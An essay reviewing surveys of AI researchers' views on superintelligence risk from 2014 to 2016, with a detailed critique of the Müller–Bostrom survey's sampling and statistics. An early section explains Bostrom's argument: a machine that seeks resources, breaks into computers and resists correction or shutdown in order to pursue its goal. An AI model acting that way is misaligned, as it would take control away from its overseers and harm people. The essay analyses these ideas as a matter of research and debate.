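# What AI experts believed about superintelligence risk: the survey disputes of 2014 to 2016

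## Why the beliefs of AI researchers became a point of dispute

Between 2014 and 2016, scientists, businesspeople and journalists argued in public over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could one day endanger humanity. Much of the argument was about what AI researchers themselves believed. People who took the danger seriously said that many researchers shared their concern, while skeptics said that researchers considered it far-fetched. Both sides offered questionnaires, open letters and lists of eminent people as evidence, and they disagreed about how to interpret it.

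Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, made the case for worrying about superintelligent machines in his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). He defined a superintelligence as any intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats this definition. No such intellect existed in 2014, and most AI research at the time had narrower aims.

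### Bostrom's argument

The argument starts from the possibility that machines will exceed human ability. The philosopher Vincent Müller wrote in an editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), that there is no reason to think the human level of intelligence is special, and that it is easy to imagine agents far above it. Designing machines is also intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s.

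The next point concerns the machine's goals. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies this risk, made the point in December 2014 in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He took it from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Human values are very hard to specify, so the goals that people give a machine may not match them. Even without malice, a capable enough machine will prefer to go on existing and to acquire resources, whatever its task, because both help with the task. Müller's editorial quotes an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro: a machine whose only goal is to win at chess has a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

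That leads to the problem of control. People notice and correct mistakes in ordinary software. But the chess machine can't win games if it is switched off, so it also has a reason to stop people from correcting it, and it may succeed if it is much more capable than its makers. The result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

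Every step in the argument is only a possibility, as people sympathetic to it acknowledged. Muehlhauser wrote that these points alone do not establish a serious threat, since the technical problem might look easier after a few more decades of research, or governments might cooperate as they did over the ozone layer. Müller questioned the argument's more basic assumption that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals, rather like a person.

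No step in the argument contains a date, and much of the later dispute concerned this point. Muehlhauser reported that he and Bostrom both expected human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to begin early because they thought it would take several decades, as with climate change. Bostrom compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes him as adding, "We have little idea when the detonation will occur".

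Müller granted that the matter would be more urgent if superintelligence were near, but argued that even a small chance of disaster was reason enough to act. Anyone who learned that a plane had a 3% chance of crashing, he said, would get off. The analogy is limited because getting off the plane removes the danger to the passenger, while nobody knew whether research begun in 2014 would remove the danger to humanity.

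### The warnings and the retort

Three famous people told a mass audience that AI could threaten humanity. In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said at MIT that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*). In December the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). Bill Gates joined them in January 2015, but his statement was milder than the headlines. He expected machines to do many jobs first, without being superintelligent, and to become a concern "a few decades after that" (The Fiscal Times 2015, *Bill Gates Worried About Rise Machines*). The same article traced Musk's concern to Bostrom's work.

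Musk, Hawking and Gates did not do AI research, and critics used this against them. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) dismissed Musk and Hawking as "non-AI researchers" and described the researchers who shared their fears as "in the extreme minority". Eric Horvitz, a head of Microsoft's research arm, disagreed with Gates and said he "fundamentally" did not see AI as a threat, according to NTV's *Bill Gates insists artificial intelligence is a threat*.

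The blogger Scott Alexander, who had followed the subject since about 2007, complained in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that the objection kept changing. At first, he wrote, people said that only "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After Hawking, Musk and Gates had spoken about it, people said that some academics and businesspeople might believe in it, but "never real experts in the field".

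Unlike the argument about superintelligence, that retort can be checked. "Extreme minority" is a claim about a proportion, and Popular Science gave no count to support it. Quotations from eminent researchers can show that worry is no longer a fringe view, as Grace (2017) observed in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, but they cannot settle the matter for either side. Only a survey could show how opinion is distributed, because it is hard to infer this from quotations without knowing how many researchers there are and which of them get quoted.

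The opinion of AI researchers may not deserve so much weight. Muehlhauser opened his article with a survey of them and then questioned its value, since people who build search engines and self-driving cars are not experts at long-term forecasting, and their record at predicting AI is mixed at best. He cited a review of more than 1,000 technology forecasts in which models and trend lines tended to beat expert judgement, but he thought those methods work poorly for human-level AI because it depends on breakthroughs in algorithms that no trend line captures. So expert opinion carried weight partly because the alternatives were weak. The charity evaluator GiveWell did much the same in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), which called confident forecasts "difficult or impossible" and then cited surveys of researchers anyway.

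### Four questions in one

"Are AI researchers worried about superintelligence?" sounds like a single question. It contains at least four:

1. *When* will machines match or surpass human ability?
2. Will they do so *at all*?
3. *How bad* might the outcome be?
4. Should anyone *work on the problem now*?

Answering one of these questions does little to settle the others. Muehlhauser expected a late date and a possible disaster, and wanted work to start at once. The BBC interviewed Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, as a counterweight to Hawking. Carpenter expected full artificial intelligence within a few decades. He said nobody could know whether it would help humans, ignore them or conceivably destroy them, but he bet on a good outcome.

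An earlier case dates from June 1972, when ten men from machine intelligence research and related industries met on Lake Como to discuss the threats that intelligent machines might pose to humanity. They put off any action, saying it was "too early" to speculate about social effects. The historical study *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* treats that explanation as disingenuous and attributes the delay partly to fears for research funding.

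A researcher who said "I'm not worried" could mean that superintelligent machines were impossible, a century away, likely to be friendly, or someone else's responsibility. Bill Gates had already said that the danger was decades away. Anyone who replied that researchers expected nothing soon was agreeing with him about the timing, without addressing how bad the outcome might be.

### How to read a survey of opinions

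Suppose five researchers put the probability that superintelligence would end in catastrophe at 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 70%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, but the mean is 18%, mostly because one researcher answered 70%.

The 18% is the average probability the researchers gave for catastrophe, so it would be wrong to report it as "18% of researchers believe in catastrophe". One researcher in five thinks catastrophe more likely than not, and nobody gave an answer close to 18%. If all five had answered 18%, the mean would be the same and the median would rise to 18%. None of them would expect a catastrophe, though all would see a risk six times that of Müller's plane. The share of researchers who expect catastrophe therefore can't be worked out from the average probability, or the average from the share.

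The 18% here is the mean probability of existential catastrophe in Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey, so the mix-up matters. Careful readers make it too. Alexander wrote that on average "75% believe" superintelligence will follow within thirty years of human-level AI, but 75% was the median *probability* in that survey, not the share of respondents who believed it.

The mean and median of forecast dates can differ greatly, because no forecast can fall before the present but some fall very far in the future. In Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), *Machine Intelligence Survey*, one respondent gave 3050 as the year by which there was a 50% chance of human-level machines. With thirty-odd answers, changing one from 2050 to 3050 raises the mean by about thirty years but barely changes the median.

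The *response rate* is the share of the people asked who answered. A low rate distorts the result only if the people who didn't answer hold different views from those who did, which is called *non-response bias*. If 40 people out of 100 answer and half of them call the risk serious, the true share among the hundred could be anything from 20% to 80%. This bias can arise when critics refuse to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Even a high response rate doesn't make a survey representative if the questions went only to enthusiasts.

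A *conditional question* asks people to assume something before they answer. Müller and Bostrom, for instance, told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist at some point, and then asked how good or bad its effects would be. They defined HLMI as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This lets people who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive estimate its harm, but their estimates apply only if it does arrive. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of ever existing, and catastrophe an 18% chance if it does, puts the overall chance of catastrophe from HLMI at 0.5 × 0.18, or 9%.

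### Polls before 2012

People had been asking such questions for forty years, mostly of small, convenient groups. The earliest known results come from Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine intelligence at Edinburgh, who reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie 1973). Asked how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence, 1 chose ten years, 17 chose twenty, 19 chose fifty and 25 chose more than fifty. (Müller and Bostrom print these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are almost certainly head counts.) On that reading, 37 of 62 expected such a system by about 2022. It is unknown how the 67 were chosen, and the research group AI Impacts notes in *Michie Survey* that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll.

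The next audience was far more doubtful. In July 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the summer workshop there that launched the field. Participants used wireless handsets to vote on when machines could first simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 votes, 50 went to "more than 50 years" and another 50 to "never". Müller and Bostrom later obtained the counts from the organisers.

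The 41% vote for "never" is weaker evidence of the profession's view than it looks. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* includes two cautions from Muehlhauser, that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. On the same day, the participants voted on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and "never" got only 15 of 110 votes, or 14%. The two questions differ, but someone quoting the "never" share could choose whichever number suited their argument.

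Specialists in artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines with broad rather than specialised ability, gave much earlier dates. For *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington in March 2009. The median respondent saw an even chance that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires conversing well enough to seem human. As AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes, people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive.

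*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a popular summary by the same three researchers, said their results broadly agreed with the Dartmouth votes because both showed significant numbers of informed people expecting human-level machines around mid-century. This is a generous reading, since only 23 of the 123 Dartmouth votes fell within fifty years.

Sandberg and Bostrom polled a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011 and got 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. They asked when a machine would be able to substitute for humans "in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those requiring scientific creativity and social skills. The median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. Two respondents thought it would never happen.

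There was less evidence about researchers' views on harm, but it did not suggest that worry was new or confined to outsiders. Michie asked the computer scientists in his survey about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called it "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Michie did not record how many replied, so the split may rest on fewer than 67 people. Most of the group thought that success would enhance human culture rather than let it wither.

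In a survey at the AGI-09 conference, 21 participants estimated the chance of an outcome bad for humanity if the first machine to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Goertzel and colleagues reported that the answers "diverged wildly". Four participants put the chance above 60% in every scenario. Some feared the machine itself, and others the people who would control it.

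Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents divided 100% among outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and the weight was concentrated at both ends, which an average would have concealed. Many individuals gave a lot of weight to both extremes, so the result did not come from a disagreement between optimists and pessimists.

However, only 8 of the 35 respondents named AI or robotics as their main field, and Sandberg and Bostrom called it an informal poll of "an already self-selected group". None of these polls could show what AI researchers in general believed. Müller and Bostrom gave the small samples and the particular groups polled as reasons for a new survey, which included the most-cited authors in the field.

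## Whom the Müller–Bostrom survey asked, and when they expected human-level machines

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom emailed about 550 people a link to a short online form. Three of its questions were about the respondent. The other four were about the future of AI: which research methods were promising, when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, how soon a far more capable machine would follow, and what the long-run effect on humanity would be.

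### The four groups

Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups they could reach, which had little in common, instead of drawing a random sample of AI researchers.

The *PT-AI* group was the audience of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. They received the questionnaire more than a year later, and 43 of 88 answered (49%). AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* describes the group, based on the list of speakers, as a fairly even mix of philosophers, computer scientists and others. Müller and Bostrom thought that most of the group did no technical work and that many distrusted large claims about easy progress.

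The *AGI* group came from two linked conferences held in Oxford in December 2012, one on building artificial general intelligence and one on its impacts and risks. Müller and Bostrom organised the conference on impacts and hosted the other. They announced the poll at the meeting, sent it about ten days later, and got answers from 72 of 111 people (65%). Nearly all of this group did technical work, and they believed that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence.

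*EETN* is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. Müller and Bostrom could not get its members' individual addresses, so in April 2013 they wrote to the mailing list. Of about 250 members, 26 answered (10%).

The *TOP100* group came from a ranking of AI authors by total citations on Microsoft Academic Search, a database of scholarly papers. In May 2013 Müller and Bostrom replaced the dead authors on the list with living ones, keeping the total at a hundred, and searched the web for their addresses. Twenty-nine of them answered. Most members of this group did technical work, they were older than the average academic, and many were American.

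The survey asked 549 people and received 170 answers, a response rate of 31%. The rate was highest in the groups that knew who was writing to them, and Müller and Bostrom explained the differences the same way. As a result, 115 of the 170 answers (68%) came from people who had attended a conference that one or both of them had organised or hosted. Somewhat fewer than 170 separate people answered, because anyone in two groups got one questionnaire but was counted in both.

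Whatever its faults, the sample consisted mostly of people with technical backgrounds. Of the 170 respondents, 107 gave computer science as their home discipline, 20 gave philosophy, and 14 gave psychology or cognitive science. On average, respondents rated their own technical expertise in AI at 6.26 on a scale from 0 to 9. Well-known researchers including Stuart Russell, Tom Dietterich, Bart Selman and Benjamin Kuipers signed remarks collected in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page on the Thessaloniki conference's website. Russell wrote that progress was rapid and that the field needed to take itself seriously. Kuipers thought that "unknown unknowns" mattered most in judging whether and when HLMI would come.

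### What respondents had to imagine

Müller and Bostrom chose the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) because nobody was using it. They feared that a familiar term such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" would associate the questionnaire with one camp and deter others. "Human-level intelligence" also provoked resistance and was hard to define. So they defined HLMI by its performance in "most human professions".

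This precaution was incomplete. The covering letter to the TOP100 authors said that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so anyone likely to be put off by the word "superintelligence" saw it before the first question. When Bostrom (2014) reported the results in *Superintelligence*, he spelled out HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence" but kept the questionnaire's definition.

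The definition was also ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom conceded afterwards that they should have explained "most", which could mean most existing professions or the professions that most working people do. One anonymous respondent asked whether a system built for a single profession would count. If so, the respondent thought, machines might already qualify, depending on how finely one divides human work. Rolf Pfeifer, a robotics researcher, pointed out that new professions appear all the time and that the list would be completely different by the time HLMI arrived. Caspar Bowden wondered whether HLMI needed a body, since a disembodied program could be an accountant or a lawyer but not a tennis player.

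Two respondents who agreed about the pace of research could therefore give dates decades apart if one imagined a collection of specialised programs and the other a single machine that can learn any job. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), wrote that the questions "invite us not to think carefully." He objected that they compared machines with unaided humans, when people would by then have machines to help them.

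### The dates

Müller and Bostrom first asked respondents to tick the research approaches that they thought might contribute most to HLMI, so that they would consider what HLMI would involve before giving dates. Respondents were then asked to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist. The form accepted any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never".

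The table gives the median answers. Its last two columns show the probability respondents gave to superintelligence arriving within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI.

| Group | Answers | 10% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
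| EETN | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The median dates for a 50% chance of human-level machines were surprisingly close. Philosophers in Thessaloniki, Greek computer scientists and the most-cited authors in AI gave dates within two years of each other, and only the AGI group gave an earlier one. Bostrom noted that Nils Nilsson, who had spent a long career in AI research and written a history of the field, gave similar dates in an interview, with a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100.

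Although the medians were close, individual experts disagreed widely. Within the TOP100 group, the 50% dates had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 110 years, and a few very distant dates pulled the mean to 2072. In the sample as a whole, the mean 50% date was 2081 and the mean 90% date was 2183. In the PT-AI comments, Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu Laboratories expected HLMI between 2017 and 2025. Marios Daoutis thought it foreseeable in the next 50 to 100 years, if research were better organised. C. D. Spyropoulos did not believe that a digital machine could ever combine the many different abilities that human work requires.

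### How the mix of groups produced 2040

The overall date for a 50% chance of human-level machines is the same as the AGI group's. That group gave 72 of the 170 responses, or 42%, while the TOP100 group gave 17%.

Including the AGI group, who came from the Oxford conferences, made the survey's overall median date eight to ten years earlier. The other three groups, PT-AI, EETN and TOP100, had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050. The median of a pooled sample lies between the lowest and highest medians of its groups, so without the AGI group the overall median would have been between 2048 and 2050 instead of 2040.

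The AGI group differed from the most-cited authors in more than its dates. In the question about research approaches, 46% of the AGI respondents chose whole brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a human brain in software. Not one of the TOP100 authors did. (Across the whole sample, Müller and Bostrom found no useful correlation between the approaches people favoured and the dates they gave.)

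The AGI group may still have been right. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, examined a separate collection of public predictions. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Grace (2014) found that AGI researchers' predictions resembled the more optimistic half of those by other AI researchers, with medians no more than a few decades apart. One explanation is that people who think general intelligence is within reach are more likely to work on it. Another, she wrote, is that those closest to the work can see how promising it is.

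The 2040 figure doesn't describe AI researchers in general. Each group's weight in it depended on how many people came to a conference and how many of them replied to an email. Müller and Bostrom allowed for this in their abstract, where they gave "around 2040–2050" as the date by which human-level machines had an even chance of arriving. Bostrom's book gives 2040 in the text and lists the groups separately in a table.

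Some later summaries give the whole sample's dates as those of the TOP100 group. AI Impacts lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the TOP100, and Grace's reading-group notes make the same mistake. A reader of either would conclude that the most-cited authors in AI gave even odds of human-level machines by 2040, when their date was 2050.

### What happened to "never"

The averages exclude respondents who clicked "never", of whom there were 2 at the 10% level, 7 (4.1%) at the 50% level and 28 (16.5%) at the 90% level.

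Someone who clicked "never" for 90% saw no year by which HLMI had a 90% chance of arriving, but may still have thought it more likely than not to arrive eventually. Only the 7 who clicked "never" for 50% put the chance of HLMI ever arriving below one half. That is a far smaller share than the 41% of votes for "never" at Dartmouth in 2006, but the Dartmouth organisers had a different audience and offered no way to express a probability.

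Leaving out 7 answers barely affects the median. The median of the 163 dated answers is the 82nd, and if the 7 are added after the latest date, it falls between the 85th and the 86th. The shift is larger at the 90% level, where 142 answers are dated. Their median, between the 71st and the 72nd, gives the published date of 2075. With all 170 answers included, the median again falls between the 85th and the 86th, fourteen places later. The median for the whole sample is therefore probably later than 2075, but how many years later depends on the individual answers.

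The means depend even more on how "never" answers are treated. "Never" has no numerical value, so including it in a mean requires choosing a year for it. If it counts as 5000, the latest year on the form, the mean 50% date goes from 2081 to about 2201, and the mean 90% date from 2183 to about 2647. These figures are no better than the published ones, since 5000 is an arbitrary choice, but the size of the change shows why a mean date is a poor summary of answers like these.

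When asked about research approaches, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only 7 clicked "never" when asked for the year by which human-level machines would have a 50% chance of existing. Some of the 30 may have left the dates blank or answered inconsistently, or the published table may contain an error. If the 17.8% is right, the sample included more outright doubters than the date answers suggest.

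Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist, complained that the form made sense only for people who believed HLMI was possible. He wanted a box for those who merely doubted it, and he found it odd that the later questions made non-believers assume HLMI would exist.

### From HLMI to superintelligence

The next question was also conditional on HLMI being developed. Respondents estimated how likely it was that within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30 years, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Müller and Bostrom treated this as superintelligence. This is a lower bar than Bostrom's own definition, which requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest.

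Few respondents expected a sudden leap to superintelligence. The overall median probability that it would arrive within 2 years of HLMI was 10%, and no group's median exceeded 15%. The groups disagreed much more about the probability within 30 years than they had about HLMI. The AGI group's median was 90% and the TOP100 group's was 50%. The overall median was 75%, above every group's except AGI's. The overall mean was only 62%, because some respondents gave very low probabilities.

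Müller and Bostrom summarised this by writing that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. That is a fair summary of the AGI group's views, but the most-cited authors saw no more than a 50% chance of superintelligence within that time.

Müller and Bostrom went further in their conclusion, writing that "the experts think that superintelligence is likely to come in a few decades". Multiplying the survey's medians gives a rough test of this claim. For the whole sample, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI give 0.5 × 0.75, or about 38%, by 2070. For the TOP100 authors, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, by 2080. Both figures are too low, because HLMI might arrive after the 50% date and superintelligence might follow quickly. Starting from the 90% dates instead gives 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68%, by 2105 for the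 whole sample, and 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, by 2100 for the TOP100 authors.

Multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate, because the respondent with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Still, the most-cited authors seem to have thought superintelligence had about a 50% chance of arriving this century, which is a much weaker claim than "likely" in "a few decades". Müller and Bostrom never asked when superintelligence would arrive, but a 2016 poll of Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence did, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

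### The people who did not answer

In their letter to the TOP100 authors, Müller and Bostrom wrote that the questionnaire would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". They asked recipients to respond even if they thought the exercise futile. They sent two reminders, but 71 of the 100 did not answer.

Skeptics may have been less likely to answer the survey. Hubert Dreyfus was in the PT-AI group because he had been a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference. He called the questionnaire biased and told Müller and Bostrom that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was "misguided" and ignored the failure of all work in AI. Answering would have required him to accept a premise he rejected. But some people who agreed with him did answer, including an anonymous respondent who wrote that AI would "go nowhere worthy" until the field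 dealt with Dreyfus's objections.

Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London, took part but objected to the choice of participants. In the PT-AI comments, he said he suspected "an over-optimistic bias" unless the sample came from a broad range of engineers and technologists working in AI. He also thought a machine might match humans in several separate, tightly specified jobs without matching them in most jobs at once. He said that reading the question this way meant he had to answer "never" for the date and zero for superintelligence. If he answered that way on the form, none of the average dates in the results include his opinion.

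The figures support part of Bishop's complaint, since the AGI group was more optimistic than the rest and had the largest share of the answers. But a shortage of engineers does not explain the group's optimism, because most of its members did technical work, and the PT-AI theorists gave almost the same 50% date as the TOP100 authors. The AGI group differed from the others in its commitment to general intelligence as a goal.

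Müller and Bostrom wanted to know what the majority who had not responded thought, so they picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer. They left out the AGI group because it already seemed biased in the opposite direction, and EETN because they could not tell which of its members had replied. Three of the 28 answered, one from PT-AI and two from TOP100.

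The two TOP100 authors expected HLMI much sooner than their colleagues did. Their average 50% date was 2025, 25 years before the group's median of 2050, and their 90% date was five years later. The PT-AI respondent gave a 50% date later than the group's median but earlier than its mean. (The two published differences do not quite agree, since one implies 2083 and the other 2103.) Müller and Bostrom reported no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but conceded that so small a sample "forbids confident judgment".

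Three answers could hardly have provided such support. Suppose that 60% of the silent TOP100 authors expected HLMI later than 2050. The chance that two of them picked at random would both give earlier dates is still 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The three were also not a random sample, because 25 of the 28 ignored a personal appeal as well. People who answer a third or fourth request were probably busy before. The follow-up needed to reach people like Dreyfus, who think the whole exercise is a waste of time and are the least likely to answer.

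About half of the 29 TOP100 respondents, say 15, gave a 50% date of 2050 or earlier. The share of the full hundred who would have done so could be anywhere from 15%, if all 71 of the others would have given later dates, to 86%, if none of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but we cannot narrow the range from the answers alone.

### What Müller and Bostrom made of the dates

Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception" of experts, "not to get well-founded predictions". They knew that forecasts of AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when people are asked, and they advised taking the results with "some grains of salt". They thought it might be worthwhile to repeat the questionnaire later and compare the answers.

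Grace gave an example of how much forecasts can depend on the way the question is asked. The economist Robin Hanson had asked researchers how far their own branch of AI had come in the past 20 years, as a fraction of the distance left to human ability. Many said around 5%. Grace took such answers to imply that human-level ability was about 200 years away, which is very hard to reconcile with even odds of reaching it by 2040 or 2050. Hanson's survey was small and informal. The 200 years would shrink if progress sped up, though his respondents tended to say that it was not speeding up.

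Bostrom drew a more modest conclusion in his book than he and Müller did in their paper. He wrote that the surveys and interviews did not support any strong conclusion, because the samples were small, the selection was skewed and, above all, subjective opinions of this kind are unreliable. He took the results to suggest only that HLMI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. He thought this was enough to make the subject "worth a closer look".

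Bostrom also thought the medians put too little probability on late dates. A 10% chance that HLMI would still not exist by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low to him. But he gave a higher probability than the respondents did to superintelligence following soon after HLMI, which would leave less time to react.

Grace's readers argued over whether Bostrom was entitled to overrule a large group of specialists. One replied that he had probably thought about the question for longer than almost any of the respondents, and called a 90% probability of human-level machines by 2075 "essentially indefensible". Another suggested that working scientists think in terms of grants and careers, while Bostrom's job was to think about the very long term.

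Bostrom has since come to think the matter more urgent. In an interview with GULAN Media (2026), he said that superintelligence was now "near enough that it is a concern for the present generation", though he gave no year.

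## What the Müller–Bostrom survey found about harm to humanity

Müller and Bostrom asked about the effects of human-level machines separately from their timing, because a respondent who expected them by 2040 might look forward to them or dread them. In the fourth question, they told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and asked, "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?"

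Each respondent divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The form displayed the total in red unless it was exactly 100%. Someone who thought disaster unlikely but possible could put 5% on it and spread the other 95% over the rest. Müller and Bostrom did not define "existential catastrophe" on the form.

The table gives the mean answers in per cent. Its last column adds the two bad outcomes together. (Because of rounding, the PT-AI row adds up to 99 and the AGI row to 101.)

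| Group | Answers | Extremely good | Good on balance | Roughly neutral | Bad on balance | Existential catastrophe | Both bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| AGI | 72 | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| EETN | 26 | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 | 19 |
| TOP100 | 29 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| All | 170 | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 | 31 |

All four groups considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The gap was wide among the TOP100 authors, who gave good outcomes 60% and bad ones 21%, and much narrower in the PT-AI group, at 41% and 35%.

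### Where "one in three" comes from

In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom wrote that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at "about one in three". The exact figure is 31%, the sum of 13% for "on balance bad" and 18% for existential catastrophe.

No group's own figure is close to 31%. PT-AI and AGI gave 35% and 36%, EETN and TOP100 gave 19% and 21%, and the overall mean falls in the gap. It falls nearer the top because PT-AI and AGI supplied 115 of the 170 answers. Multiplying each group's figure by its number of answers reproduces the result:

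(43 × 35 + 72 × 36 + 26 × 19 + 29 × 21) ÷ 170 ≈ 30.6%

If the four groups count equally, the chance of a bad outcome falls to about 28%, and the chance of existential catastrophe falls from 18% to 14%. (The published 18% is itself slightly odd. Weighting the group means by size gives 17.0% for catastrophe and 13.6% for "on balance bad", which is more of a difference than rounding explains, though the sum of the two comes out right.)

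Equal weights are no more correct than the original ones, because they count 26 Greek researchers as much as 72 people from the Oxford conferences. The right weights depend on whose opinion one wants to know. For published AI researchers, EETN and TOP100 are the obvious groups to use. Together they put the chance of a bad outcome at 20%, or "one in five" instead of "one in three", and the chance of existential catastrophe at 7%.

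Müller and Bostrom noticed the gap between the groups and described it as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" people, with PT-AI and AGI on the theoretical side. But most of the AGI group did technical work. PT-AI and AGI did share a connection to conferences that Müller or Bostrom had run. One of the two Oxford conferences was about the risks of general AI, but just 7 of the 111 people invited from the AGI group had attended only that one.

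The AGI group also gave unusually high odds to extreme outcomes, putting 52% on the best and worst combined, against 28% for the TOP100 authors. Excluding the AGI group lowers the estimated chance of existential catastrophe to about 12%. Bostrom wrote in his book that he, too, thought extremely good and extremely bad outcomes somewhat more likely than the respondents as a whole did.

The PT-AI answers are harder to attribute to enthusiasm for the subject, because many in that group distrusted large claims about progress in AI. The group still gave existential catastrophe a probability of 18%, more than twice the TOP100 figure. Respondents could evidently doubt that researchers would build such machines easily and still fear the result if they did.

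These comparisons are rough because the groups are small. A single TOP100 respondent who put 100% on catastrophe would account for 3.4 of that group's 8 percentage points, so the difference between 8% for TOP100 and 6% for EETN means very little. Müller and Bostrom published medians and standard deviations as well as means for the dates, but only means for harm. The abstract therefore combines median dates with a mean probability of harm, which a few extreme answers could have raised. However, more than half of the TOP100 authors saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome, according to MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, so that group's 21% did not come only from a few alarmed individuals.

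### Human-level machines or superintelligence?

The question was about HLMI and did not mention anything more intelligent. But Müller and Bostrom reported the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", and in their abstract the "one in three" figure comes right after a sentence about the move to superintelligence.

The two readings may differ little for someone who thinks superintelligence will eventually follow HLMI. The question was about the long run, and it came directly after one about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, so many respondents probably had such machines in mind. But the median TOP100 respondent gave superintelligence only a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years of HLMI. Such a respondent could assign a 13% probability to "on balance bad" while thinking mostly of unemployment.

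Some respondents described harms that would not require a superintelligence. In the PT-AI comments, one anonymous respondent imagined a society in which a few very rich owners of the technology leave the majority with very little. Another expected the biggest social problem to be distributing the wealth that machines produce when they replace human labour. Bill Hibbard, who has written about AI and politics, thought the main danger was that AI would let a small group of people dominate everyone else, rather than that it would wipe humanity out.

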